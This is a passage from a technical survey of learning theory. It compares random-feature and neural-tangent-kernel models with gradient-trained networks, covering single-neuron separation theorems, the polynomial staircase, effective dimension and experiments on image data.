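Suppose the same random features could match each of the wave's neurons to within a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$, using moderate readout weights. Adding up these matches with the coefficients in $\psi$ would then approximate the wave. There are about $6d^2$ coefficients, each of size at most 2, so the total error would be at most about $12d^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=1/(50d^2)$, that is 0.24, for a squared error of 0.058, which is well below 1/6. This contradicts the lower bound for the wave, so the features must fail to match at least one neuron this closely with moderate weights.

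The argument so far applies to a typical direction $w$. For features built on a random linear map, rotational symmetry extends it to all directions. Rotating the target and the rows of $W$ together leaves the distributions of the inputs and the rows unchanged, so a bias that is hard in one direction is equally hard in any other. Theorem 4.2 cannot use this symmetry argument because its features may favor some directions.

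The final step uses the identity $\max(0,\alpha z)=\alpha\max(0,z)$ for positive $\alpha$. Multiplying everything by $d^2$ increases the length of the weight vector from $d$ to $d^3$, the largest bias from about $6d^2$ to about $6d^4$, and the tolerated error from $1/(50d^2)$ to $1/50$.

Two details in the proof don't quite match the theorems. The 1/50 that comes out of the last step is a root-mean-square error, whereas the theorems set 1/50 as the bound on the squared error. The proof therefore only rules out squared errors below 1/2,500. This is easy to repair, since weight vectors about seven times as long would give the stated figure. (The paper's introduction also gives the length as $d^2$, which is left over from an earlier version.)

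The second, more awkward mismatch is that the theorems fix the bias before the features are drawn, while the proof only shows that for each typical draw some neuron in the wave is hard, and that neuron could differ between draws. With $6d^2+2$ candidates, the argument as written only guarantees a bias that is hard in about one draw out of $6d^2+2$, not in nearly all draws. The later proof by Kamath, Montasser and Srebro avoids this problem by averaging over the draws.

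### How close a match the theorems demand

A squared error of 1/50 sounds lenient, but the target's outputs are huge. The standard deviation of $w^*\cdot x$ is $d^3$. When the bias is small beside that, the neuron is off for half the inputs and its mean square is about $d^6/2$. The relative error, meaning the squared error as a fraction of what a model that always outputs zero would get, is then

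$$\frac{1/50}{d^6/2}=\frac{1}{25\,d^6}.$$

For $d=100$ this is $4\times10^{-14}$. The square root gives a typical error of about $2\times10^{-7}$ of the typical output, which is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers often used for network weights.

Remark 4.2 in the paper trades the length of the weight vector against the accuracy, so one can restate the result for a neuron of length one. The bias is then at most $6d+1$, and the theorem rules out root-mean-square errors below $1/(50d^3)$ unless the number of features or the readout weights are exponentially large. For $d=100$ that is an error of $2\times10^{-8}$, or a relative squared error of 8 in $10^{16}$. (The remark uses the root-mean-square error that the proof supports, which makes this figure 50 times smaller than the one above.)

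A steep ReLU is a gentle one multiplied by a constant, so the neuron's steepness isn't a separate source of difficulty. The theorems show that random features can't match a neuron to many decimal places.

At lower accuracy, the number of features needed is no longer exponential in the dimension. Under Gaussian inputs, the best quadratic polynomial in $w^*\cdot x$ captures 97.7% of the mean square of a neuron without bias. In 100 dimensions, the quadratic polynomials form a space of dimension 5,151, so that many fixed features are enough to match every unbiased neuron, in any direction and at any steepness, with a relative error of 2.3%. Any smaller fixed error can be reached with polynomials of some higher fixed degree, and the number of features is then still polynomial in $d$. An exponential lower bound for unbiased neurons is therefore possible only if the required accuracy increases with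 the dimension.

The factor of $d^6$ is partly an artifact of the proof. At $d=100$ the wave extends 600 standard deviations in each direction, but Gaussian inputs almost never go beyond eight. A wave that stops at eight has about 800 neurons instead of 60,002, so fewer errors can add up. The same argument then rules out relative errors below about 5 in $10^{12}$, a threshold that shrinks like $1/d^4$. This is a large improvement, but it still rules out only extremely accurate approximations.

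Other separations from the same period have a similar weakness. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that in most earlier examples the best kernel method also gets close to zero error, though not as close as gradient descent. They construct learning problems on which gradient descent reaches zero error and no kernel of reasonable size does much better than always outputting zero.

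A random-feature model with a relative error of 2% would be good enough for many prediction tasks, so the accuracy in the single-neuron theorems does not matter for every use. But the theorems were originally meant as an objection to the 2018–2019 proofs about over-parameterized networks, and that objection is still fair. Those proofs were meant to explain why gradient descent works, and gradient descent can learn a single neuron to any accuracy.

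### Dropping the limit on readout weights

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the bound need not depend on the readout weights. Kamath and colleagues proved this a year later, using the same periodic function but a different counting argument.

The readout weights enter the original proof because it bounds each feature's correlation with the wave separately. A model could in principle multiply those tiny correlations by enormous weights. Kamath and colleagues instead look for a large set of waves that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They draw

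$$M=\tfrac12e^{c_2d/3}$$

random directions and show that with probability at least one half, every pair of waves has an inner product of at most $1/(2M)$. By the dimension count from the previous section, $r$ features then can't come close to most of the $M$ waves unless $r$ is comparable to $M$, whatever the readout weights are. Splitting the waves into neurons and rescaling works much as before.

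In their Theorem 21, the class of targets contains all neurons with weight vectors up to some length of order $d^3$ and biases up to some size of order $d^4$. The proof arrives at $14d^3$ and $98d^4$, but both should be larger by a constant factor of about $\sqrt3$ because the wave's mean square is 1/3 and not 1. For any way of drawing the features, reaching an expected squared error below 1/2 on every neuron in the class takes at least $e^{\Omega(d)}$ features, meaning a number that grows exponentially with $d$. (The paper's threshold is 1/4, because of the factor of 1/2 in its squared error.)

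This is stronger than Theorem 4.2 because it bounds the number of features alone. Like Theorem 4.2, it shows that for any given kind of feature, some neuron in the class is hard, but it doesn't identify which one. If the features come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, the expected error depends only on the neuron's length and bias, so the neuron is again hard in every direction. The relative accuracy hasn't improved, since an error of 1/2 on a target of length $14d^3$ or more is again a fraction of order $1/d^6$.

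The class can also shrink to neurons with nonnegative bias, which will help in comparing the two halves of the separation. Every ReLU satisfies

$$\max(0,\,w\cdot x-\beta)=(w\cdot x-\beta)+\max(0,\,-w\cdot x+\beta).$$

A neuron with negative bias $-\beta$ thus differs only by a linear function from the neuron with positive bias $\beta$ and the opposite weight vector. Adding the $d$ input coordinates and a constant to any set of features lets the model produce all linear functions, so the enlarged model does equally well on both neurons. The exponential lower bound still applies to the enlarged model, which therefore fails on some neuron with a nonnegative bias. The original model has fewer features, so it does no better on that neuron.

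Wu and Long (2021), in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks*, removed the special bias as well. Their inputs lie on the unit sphere, and their random features are neurons with directions drawn uniformly. They begin with an exact formula for the best that $m$ fixed features can do. Let $v$ be a random unit vector and $\sigma$ the activation function. Averaged over all directions $v$, the smallest possible squared error for neurons $\sigma(v\cdot x)$ is

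$$\sum_{j>m}\lambda_j,$$

where $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel $k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_v[\sigma(v\cdot x)\sigma(v\cdot x')]$. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the neurons' average mean square lies along one of a set of perpendicular functions. The best $m$ features are the functions with the largest eigenvalues, and the rest is lost. For $M$ parities all the eigenvalues equal $1/M$, and the formula reduces to the earlier $1-m/M$.

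For ReLUs, this gives a lower bound of

$$C_d\,m^{-3/(d-1)}$$

on the squared error, where $C_d$ shrinks only polynomially with $d$. Wu and Long show that it applies to any single neuron, with no condition on the readout weights. In 100 dimensions, it takes $2^{33}$ times as many features, or about 8.6 billion times, to cut the bound in half. But because $C_d$ shrinks, this is again a result about accuracies that get finer as the dimension grows. The width that random ReLUs need for smooth targets likewise depends on the accuracy and the target's slope as well as on the dimension, as *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* shows.

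### Can gradient descent learn the same neuron?

For the separation to hold, gradient descent must be able to learn the neurons that defeat random features. The natural test is to train one ReLU neuron to imitate another. The trained neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the target has weights $v$ and bias $b_v$, and the loss is

$$F(w,b)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(\max(0,w\cdot x+b)-\max(0,v\cdot x+b_v)\big)^2\Big].$$

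The extreme length of the target isn't much of an obstacle. Dividing all outputs by $d^3$ turns the target into a neuron of length one. The learner must then reach a tiny relative error, but in the guarantees below, the squared distance from the target shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so a relative error of $10^{-14}$ takes only about seven times as many steps as one of $10^{-2}$.

Without biases, several guarantees existed before or soon after the lower bound. Soltanolkotabi, and later Kalan and colleagues, analyzed Gaussian inputs with a special starting point, $w=0$. The ReLU has no derivative there, so one has to choose a value, and if that value is positive, the gradient at zero is proportional to

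$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x[\max(0,v\cdot x)\,x],$$

which by symmetry points exactly along $-v$. A single step downhill finds the right direction. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, replaced this trick with an ordinary random start. They proved that gradient descent succeeds with high probability under any spherically symmetric input distribution, because the angle between the trained and target vectors keeps getting smaller.

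All these results assume a neuron without a bias, but the lower bound requires one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, found that a bias makes the problem considerably harder, but still tractable in the cases relevant here.

Training can fail because a ReLU neuron that is off for every input has zero gradient, so its parameters never change. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a small ball of radius $0.01/\sqrt d$ and the initial weights and bias are uniform between −1 and 1. With probability above 0.49, the initial bias is so negative that the neuron is off for every input. Without a bias, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) would reach the target with probability one from the same kind of initialization.

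Starting the bias at zero prevents this failure but not a related one. A target with a large negative bias is active only on a small cap of inputs at the edge of the ball. A randomly initialized neuron has roughly an even chance of not overlapping with that cap. Its gradient then contains no information about the target's direction, and gradient flow ends up at a neuron that always outputs zero. In Vardi and colleagues' example, this does little harm because the target itself is zero on all but an exponentially small fraction of inputs.

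Their main positive result is that gradient descent avoids these dead regions and converges to the target if it starts with a loss even slightly below that of the zero function and takes small enough steps. The loss never rises, and every bad stationary point has the same loss as the zero function, so training can't reach one. A small random weight vector with zero bias meets the condition on the initial loss with probability exponentially close to one if the target's bias isn't too negative.

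The guaranteed number of training steps is polynomial in $d$ but extremely large. It is of order $d^{22}$ for inputs of length around $\sqrt d$, which is typical of Gaussian inputs. The guarantee is even weaker for negative biases, because the rate contains the twelfth power of a lower bound on the input density. For a Gaussian and a target bias one standard deviation below zero, that density bound is about $3\times10^{-25}$. These numbers come from a cautious proof and are not estimates of actual training time.

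This result also formally assumes inputs of bounded length, which Gaussian inputs don't have. Vardi and colleagues say they assume this mainly for simplicity and that the result extends to Gaussian inputs. Their other convergence theorem directly covers spherically symmetric inputs, including Gaussian ones, and targets with nonnegative bias, and its number of steps grows only like $d^4$. But the starting point must be within distance one of a target of length one, counting the difference in bias.

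That is enough to cover the hard neurons, because they can be taken to have nonnegative bias. At $d=100$, their bias is also at most eight standard deviations above zero, because a neuron with a larger bias is almost never off. Such a neuron is nearly linear, so the enlarged feature set from the reflection argument can fit it. A learner can try starting biases in steps of about $1/\sqrt d$ over this range, each with a few small random weight vectors, and keep the run with the lowest loss. This takes a few hundred runs for $d=100$, and the number grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt d$. So for Gaussian inputs, gradient descent with restarts can learn the neurons that random features can't match.

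The guarantees with a bias assume training with the exact gradient, averaged over the whole input distribution. They don't bound the number of examples needed, although Vardi and colleagues expect their results to carry over to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from samples. The trained model is also a single neuron, so it has the same form as the target from the start. A wide network would have to learn during training that the target depends on only one direction of the input.

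Gradient descent can also fail because of the input distribution. Yehudai and Shamir show that for any initialization that draws the weights independently, there is a distribution on the unit ball for which gradient descent fails even without a bias. It consists of $d$ inputs, one along each coordinate axis, with signs chosen so that the initial neuron is off for each of them with probability at least one half. Each weight affects only one input, and if the neuron is initially off for that input, the weight never changes. With probability exponentially close to one, at least a quarter of the weights are stuck, and the loss stays above a quarter of the zero function's loss. The failure is specific to gradient descent, since other algorithms, such as Isotron, can learn a single neuron efficiently with minimal assumptions about the inputs.

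## Which functions random features do represent cheaply

A random-feature model of moderate size does well on many functions. It can approximate smooth functions and low-degree polynomials to moderate accuracy, though it can't fit most parities or match a single neuron to many decimal places. For some kinds of input, theorists can predict the error of the best readout almost exactly from the number of features.

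### Smooth functions at moderate accuracy

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* gives upper and lower bounds on the number of random ReLU features needed to approximate such functions on the cube $[-1,1]^d$, with inputs uniform on the cube. For a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$, only the ratio $\rho=L/\epsilon$ matters, since multiplying the function and the error by the same number changes nothing. The number $r$ of features that suffices for every $L$-Lipschitz function, and that the hardest of them requires, satisfies

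$$\log r\;\asymp\;\min\Big\{\rho^2\log\Big(\frac{d}{\rho^2}+2\Big),\;\;d\,\log\Big(\frac{\rho^2}{d}+2\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to a constant factor.

Both bounds come from counting waves. Take the sines and cosines of $\pi K\cdot x$, where $K$ is a vector of $d$ integers. Scaled to size one, these waves are orthonormal on the cube, and a longer $K$ means a faster wave. If wave $K$ has coefficient $\alpha_K$ in $f$, then the mean squared slope of $f$ is $\pi^2\sum_K\alpha_K^2\|K\|^2$, which is at most $L^2$. The fast waves therefore contribute little to $f$:

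$$\sum_{\|K\|>\rho}\alpha_K^2\;\le\;\frac{L^2}{\pi^2\rho^2}=\frac{\epsilon^2}{\pi^2}.$$

Dropping these waves adds less than a third of the permitted error. This calculation assumes that $f$ takes equal values on opposite faces of the cube, and the paper extends it to other functions by reflecting them. Each remaining wave varies in only one direction, so one can write it as an average of ReLUs, and a large enough random sample of ReLUs approximates all these averages at once. The sampling distribution depends on $\rho$ but not on the target. The lower bound uses the same waves, scaled so that none is steeper than $L$, as the perpendicular targets in the counting argument.

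The width thus depends on how many integer vectors have length at most about $\rho$. For fixed $d$, this number grows like $\rho^d$. For fixed $\rho$, it is polynomial in $d$ with degree about $\rho^2$, because an integer vector of length $\rho$ has at most $\rho^2$ nonzero entries. Once $\rho$ is as large as $\sqrt d$, the number grows exponentially with $d$.

One of the hard functions is easy to write down:

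$$f(x)=\sqrt2\,\sin\big(\pi(x_1+\dots+x_m)\big),\qquad m\le d/2.$$

If permuting the coordinates leaves the distribution of the hidden weights unchanged, a random-feature model needs at least $\tfrac14\binom dm$ features to have a 50% chance of a root-mean-square error below 1/4. In 100 dimensions, that is 18.8 million features for $m=5$ and $2.5\times10^{28}$ for $m=50$. But $f$ varies in only one direction, so for $m=50$, about a hundred ReLU neurons with that direction and staggered biases can form a zigzag that is close enough to $f$.

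A ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length one has a slope of at most 1, so for any fixed error the required width is polynomial in $d$. Without a bias, the neuron's mean square on the cube is 1/6, so a relative squared error of 10% means $\rho\approx7.7$. At that value, however, the upper bound in the formal theorem grows like $d^{482}$, while the lower bound is less than one feature. The gap is this large because the two bounds match only up to constant factors in the exponent. The bounds also concern the hardest function of a given steepness, and a single neuron is much easier to approximate.

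For the steep neurons in the single-neuron theorem, $\rho$ is far larger than $\sqrt d$, well into the exponential range.

### The polynomial staircase

Much sharper results exist for inputs that are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which behave much like Gaussian inputs when $d$ is large. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) gives the error of the best readout for any given target, up to a vanishing fraction of the target's size. It uses features $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is an activation function such as a ReLU and each $w_i$ is a random unit vector.

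Any function $f$ on the sphere is a sum of perpendicular parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The part of degree $k$ is what the best polynomial approximation gains when its degree increases from $k-1$ to $k$. If the number of features lies between $d^{k+\delta}$ and $d^{k+1-\delta}$ for some small $\delta>0$, then with high probability the smallest possible squared error is

$$\|f_{>k}\|^2+o(1)\cdot\|f\|^2,$$

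where $f_{>k}$ is the sum of all parts of degree above $k$ and $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as $d$ grows. Roughly $d^k$ random features therefore fit the part of the target up to degree $k$ and nothing above it. As features are added, the error falls in steps, like a staircase.

The number of random features needed grows quickly with the degree of the polynomial. In 100 variables, the space of polynomials has dimension 5,151 for degree at most 2, 176,851 for degree at most 3 and 4,598,126 for degree at most 4. In 1,000 variables, the dimension for degree at most 4 is about 42 billion.

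Rotational symmetry explains why extra features don't help until the next step. The distribution of the features is the same after any rotation, so a target and all its rotated copies have the same expected error. The rotated copies of a purely cubic polynomial spread evenly over the whole space of such polynomials, which has dimension 171,600 for $d=100$. By the counting argument, $r$ features then leave an expected relative error of at least

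$$1-\frac{r}{171{,}600}$$

on *every* purely cubic target, however simple. With 20,000 features, enough to fit quadratics fairly well, that is 0.88. Even $x_1^3-3x_1$, which is almost purely cubic for large $d$ and depends on one coordinate, is as hard as a cubic that involves all 100.

The positive half of the result needs an activation function with a component of every degree up to $k$. A ReLU without a bias doesn't qualify, because

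$$\max(0,z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac12|z|$$

and $|z|$ is an even function, so the components of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on are missing. Such features can't fit a purely cubic target at any width. Giving every unit a fixed bias solves the problem for almost any value of the bias.

A neuron with a weight vector of length one and no bias is a far easier target here than the cube bounds suggest. Its mean square splits among the degrees in known proportions, and in the limit of large $d$ the best readout leaves these errors:

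| Number of random features | Highest degree that helps | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| between $d$ and $d^2$ | 1 | 18.2% |
| between $d^2$ and $d^4$ | 2 | 2.3% |
| between $d^4$ and $d^6$ | 4 | 0.9% |
| between $d^6$ and $d^8$ | 6 | 0.5% |

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the error does not reach zero at any polynomial width. This separates random features from gradient descent, but the gap is small beyond width $d^2$. In 100 variables, reducing the error from 2.3% to 0.9% takes about 900 times as many features.

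The theorem describes the limit of large $d$, but simulations show the same behavior in 20 to 100 dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues used least squares to fit random ReLU features with a bias to the quadratic function that adds the squares of half the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the rest. The model did no better than a constant prediction. NTK features did learn this quadratic, but they failed on a cubic. They have $d$ coefficients per hidden unit instead of one, so with the same number of units they can fit polynomials one degree higher, but with the same number of coefficients the two models reach the same degree. Least squares on random features did much better on the cubic when the researchers drew hidden weights along the coordinate axes, which suits that function.

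The number of training examples needed rises with polynomial degree in the same steps as the number of features. For a rotation-invariant kernel $K$, the functions $K(x,x_i)$ are random features whose weight vectors are the training inputs $x_i$. With fewer than about $d^3$ examples, no rotation-invariant kernel method predicts $x_1^3-3x_1$ better than a constant does. The NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth, provided the initial weights are independent Gaussians.

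An earlier guarantee for polynomials is far looser. Theorem 3.1 of Yehudai and Shamir shows that stochastic gradient descent on a wide two-layer network does nearly as well as any polynomial of degree $k$ with bounded coefficients. The required width contains the factor

$$(12d)^{12k^2},$$

so the exponent grows with the square of the degree. For quadratics in 100 variables this factor is about $10^{148}$, compared with 5,151 independent polynomials. In exchange, the theorem covers every distribution of inputs on the unit ball and ordinary training of all the weights. It doesn't conflict with the single-neuron theorem, because matching a steep neuron closely takes a polynomial of high degree.

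### When the data vary mostly in a few directions

Inputs on a sphere vary equally in all directions, which real data rarely do. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied inputs with $d_0$ signal directions, each of variance $s^2$, and $d-d_0$ noise directions, each of variance 1. The target depends only on the signal. The staircase still holds for these inputs if one replaces $d$ with the effective dimension

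$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max\Big(d_0,\;\frac{d}{s^2}\Big).$$

The formula reflects the share of the total variance that lies in a single signal direction, which is about

$$\frac{s^2}{d_0s^2+d}=\frac{1}{d_0+d/s^2}.$$

A random weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each signal direction contributes to a hidden unit's input $w\cdot x$ in proportion to its share of the variance. The denominator is within a factor of two of $d_{\text{eff}}$.

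For example, suppose $d=1{,}024$ and $d_0=16$. If all directions have variance 1, the effective dimension is 1,024, and fitting a quadratic takes on the order of a million random features. With $s^2=16$, the effective dimension is 64, and about 4,000 features are enough. With $s^2=64$, it is 16, and hundreds of features are enough. The random features then do about as well as they would if the 16 directions that matter were known in advance.

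A network with learned features can align its hidden weights with the signal directions, so the width it needs depends on $d_0$ and not on $s$. This part of the theory only proves that good weights exist. In simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues trained networks on about a million examples of a degree-4 polynomial, with $d=1{,}024$ and $d_0=16$. These networks had much smaller errors than random features or NTK features with the same number of parameters. Their errors also depended less on $s$, though with fewer examples they grew somewhat as $s$ fell, which the theory doesn't explain.

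### Fast oscillation from few neurons

In all these results, the cost of a target increases with how quickly it oscillates relative to the spread of the data. Deep networks can produce very fast oscillation cheaply. The function

$$\tau(z)=2\max(0,z)-4\max(0,z-\tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying it $\ell$ times in a row gives a sawtooth with $2^{\ell-1}$ peaks from only $2\ell$ neurons.

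Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, used this sawtooth to compare the NTK with the best possible learning method. Their inputs lie on a circle, where the NTK's eigenvalue for waves of frequency $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$ for a network of any depth. They state that the NTK needs on the order of $4^\ell$ examples, while the best method needs at most about $\ell^4$.

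The base of 4 is doubtful because the proof applies to the sawtooth a worst-case bound over all functions with the same kernel norm. Standard rates for kernel regression suggest that about $2^\ell$ examples are enough at a fixed noise level and accuracy. The growth is exponential either way, because the kernel in effect interpolates between neighboring examples, so it needs at least as many examples as the wave has peaks.

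However, this gap doesn't show that trained networks outperform random features. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried many architectures and optimizers on sawtooths with $\ell$ of about 5 or more, and every run ended up predicting the mean.

They therefore compared ridge regression using the NTK of a depth-4 network with an ordinary two-layer ReLU network on two other kinds of target. On smooth waves with one to five half-periods, the two were comparable or the NTK was better. With 5,000 examples, the NTK's error was about $10^{-11}$ and the network's about $10^{-7}$. With 50 examples of the slowest wave, however, the network had the lower error, $2.5\times10^{-6}$ against $3.4\times10^{-5}$.

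On sparse parities, the network won by a wide margin, because training can steer its hidden weights toward the few relevant bits. The errors below are medians of three runs, and always outputting zero gives an error of 1:

| Bits | Bits in the parity | Parities of that size | Examples | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 2,000 | 0.95 | $5.0\times10^{-3}$ |
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 5,000 | 0.76 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ |
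| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 5,000 | 1.07 | $2.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 10,000 | 1.01 | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 1.02 | $5.6\times10^{-3}$ |
| 50 | 4 | 230,300 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The NTK's error is well below 1 only in the one row with more examples than parities, which fits the counting argument. Ganguli and Constantinescu describe the advantage as four to six orders of magnitude. That is right for the largest gaps in the table, but the factor is only 16 in the last row.

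### Separating two classes with random layers

Liu and Yang (2026) proved in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* that two successive layers of random ReLUs can make two classes of inputs linearly separable. With high probability, a single linear readout then classifies every input in both classes correctly, with a margin. The classes may be infinite and even unbounded.

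The theorem assumes that each class is a finite union of closed convex pieces and that pieces from different classes lie a positive distance apart. It also assumes that all the directions from points of one piece to points of a piece with the opposite label generate a closed cone that contains no complete line.

With everything else fixed, the required width of each layer grows at most linearly with the dimension that these cones span, which can be much smaller than $d$. The dependence on everything else is less favorable. For the second layer, the bound contains a factor of at least

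$$\exp\Big(\frac{C\,N\,(1+R/\gamma)^2}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $C$ is a constant, $N$ is the number of pieces in the negative class and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between opposite pieces. $R$ is the distance from the origin to the farthest piece, and $\kappa\le1$ gets smaller as the cones come closer to containing a line.

The parity of all $d$ bits shows how large this factor can get. If we group the inputs by their number of −1s, neighboring groups have opposite labels, and we can use the convex hull of each group as a piece. Each class then has about $d/2$ pieces, with $R=\sqrt d$ and $\gamma=2/\sqrt d$, so the exponent is at least of order $d^3$. The theorem therefore guarantees separation very generally, but it guarantees separation with few random features only for classes made of a few well-separated pieces.

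Without the condition on directions, random features can fail at any width. Liu and Yang give an example in the plane with three horizontal strips that extend forever to the right. The positive class consists of the strips $1\le x_2\le2$ and $-2\le x_2\le-1$, and the negative class is the strip between them, $-\tfrac12\le x_2\le\tfrac12$. Far enough to the right, the sign of a random unit's weight on $x_1$ determines whether the unit is on or off. The whole network is then an affine function there (a linear function plus a constant), and no affine function can be positive on both outer strips and negative between them. More random layers don't help, for the same reason. Two neurons with learned weights solve the problem exactly, since

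$$\max(0,x_2)+\max(0,-x_2)-\tfrac34$$

is positive on the outer strips and negative on the middle one. They work because their weight on $x_1$ is exactly zero, which a continuous random draw produces with probability zero.

### Fixed and learned features on real data

Fixed features often perform nearly as well as trained networks on ordinary image datasets, and effective dimension may explain why. Most of the variation in natural images is in the low spatial frequencies (broad patches of light and dark), and the labels depend mainly on the same frequencies, so fixed features need to cover only a modest number of directions.

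Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation in their 2020 paper with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. They compared a two-layer network of width 4,096 with two fixed-feature models, one using NTK features and the other using random features. The random-feature model had width 321,126, which gave it about as many trained parameters as the network. All three had similar accuracy on the original images. They then added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which makes the inputs vary in more directions without changing the labels. The network got worse, but the fixed-feature models got worse much faster. Replacing the low frequencies with noise instead, so that the label depended on the weaker directions, also hurt the fixed-feature models most. The same was true in tests with convolutional networks on the photographs of CIFAR-10.

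Real images have no sharp boundary between signal and noise directions. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a formula that handles the whole range of variances. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data along its $i$-th principal direction. For a rotation-invariant kernel, the eigenfunctions are approximately products of polynomials in these directions, and a product with degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$ has the eigenvalue

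$$\lambda_\alpha\approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $|\alpha|$ is the total degree and the constants $c_{|\alpha|}$ depend on the kernel. The kernel learns functions with large eigenvalues first. If all $d$ variances equal $1/d$, every polynomial of degree $k$ has the eigenvalue $c_k/d^k$, and the formula reproduces the staircase. If one direction has variance 0.2 and another 0.01, a quadratic in the first has the eigenvalue $0.04\,c_2$ and a linear function of the second has $0.01\,c_1$. The kernel then learns the quadratic first, unless $c_2$ is less than a quarter of $c_1$. Low degree alone doesn't make a function cheap.

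Karkada and colleagues proved the formula only for Gaussian data, in two limiting cases, but it also predicted kernel learning curves on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. Networks that learn their features learned polynomials of the CIFAR-5m images in the same order. This suggests that natural images rarely produce the large gap between the two kinds of model that parities do, though it doesn't show that both need the same number of examples. Learned features should save the most examples when the initial kernel matches the task poorly, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes.

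*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) measured how many examples networks need before learning features gives them an advantage. On CIFAR-10, the NTK of a Wide ResNet (a convolutional network) performed about as well as the trained network up to about 10,000 examples. The paper also tested two kinds of artificial target. One depends on a few directions of the input, and the other is a sum of products that each add new variables to an earlier one. On both, trained networks did better after about 1,000 examples, and their advantage grew to orders of magnitude with more examples.

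Göring and colleagues also argue that how much a network's features change in training is a poor measure of how useful the changes are. They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which contain nothing to generalize from. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the NTK changed by a similar amount in both cases. On the sums of products, it changed more with correct labels, but the difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, even though this had little effect on the error on new data. The number of last-layer features needed to account for 95% of the output didn't distinguish correct from shuffled labels either.

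These experiments are a good reason not to treat movement away from initialization as evidence of better features. Learned features can still be useful, as the paper's own comparisons on artificial targets show. Separation theorems compare errors directly, so they avoid this problem.

In some tasks, the features themselves are the output. Word-analogy tests, for example, check whether a model's word vectors have meaningful geometric relations. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) recounts an experiment in which the NTK scored close to zero on such a test, because its features are completely random. A parameterization that lets features change even in very wide networks scored well above zero.

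Frozen features can also outperform trained ones when a model learns several tasks in sequence, because training shared features on a new task can make them worse for earlier tasks. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports an accuracy of 81.95% with frozen random features and 80.85% with trained ones. In another comparison, on CIFAR-10, random pixel features reached 45.2% and features from a trained convolutional network reached 37.6%. The first difference is small, and neither comparison covers ordinary training on a single task, where there are no earlier tasks to harm.

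## How gradient descent finds features that random sampling misses

Many of the targets that random-feature models fail to learn depend on the input only through its projection on one unknown direction. These targets, which statisticians call single-index models, have the form $y(x)=g(\theta\cdot x)$, where $\theta$ is a unit vector and $g$ is a function of one variable. A single ReLU neuron and the cubic $x_1^3-3x_1$ are both examples. If $\theta$ were known, fitting $g$ would be an easy one-dimensional problem, so most of the difficulty lies in finding $\theta$.

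Random sampling is very unlikely to produce a feature close to the direction $\theta$ in high dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with $\theta$, and the chance of a cosine above 1/2 is less than one in $10^{60}$. But a single gradient step can often find $\theta$ from a few thousand examples.

### The first gradient

Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian, that $g$ averages to zero, and that the network outputs zero at the start. (Pairing up units with equal hidden weights and opposite readout weights ensures this.) For a unit with no bias, the gradient of the average loss with respect to $w_i$ is then

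$$-\,u_i\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,g(\theta\cdot x)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot x>0]\;x\,\big].$$

Turn the axes so that $\theta$ is the first one and $\theta\cdot x=x_1$. A random $w_i$ has hardly any weight on $x_1$, so the unit is on for about half the inputs whatever the value of $x_1$. The first entry of the expectation is therefore about half the average of $x_1\,g(x_1)$. In any other entry $j$, the factor $g(x_1)$ is almost independent of both $x_j$ and the on/off switch, and it averages to zero, so the whole entry is close to zero. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

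$$w_i\;\to\;w_i+\frac{\eta\,u_i\,\mu_1}{2}\,\theta,\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb{E}[z\,g(z)],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The number $\mu_1$ is the slope of the best linear fit to $g$. If it isn't zero, every hidden unit moves along the same line, toward $\theta$ when $u_i\mu_1$ is positive and toward $-\theta$ when it is negative. A step that adds $3\theta$ to a weight vector of length one raises its cosine with $\theta$ from 0.03 to 0.95.

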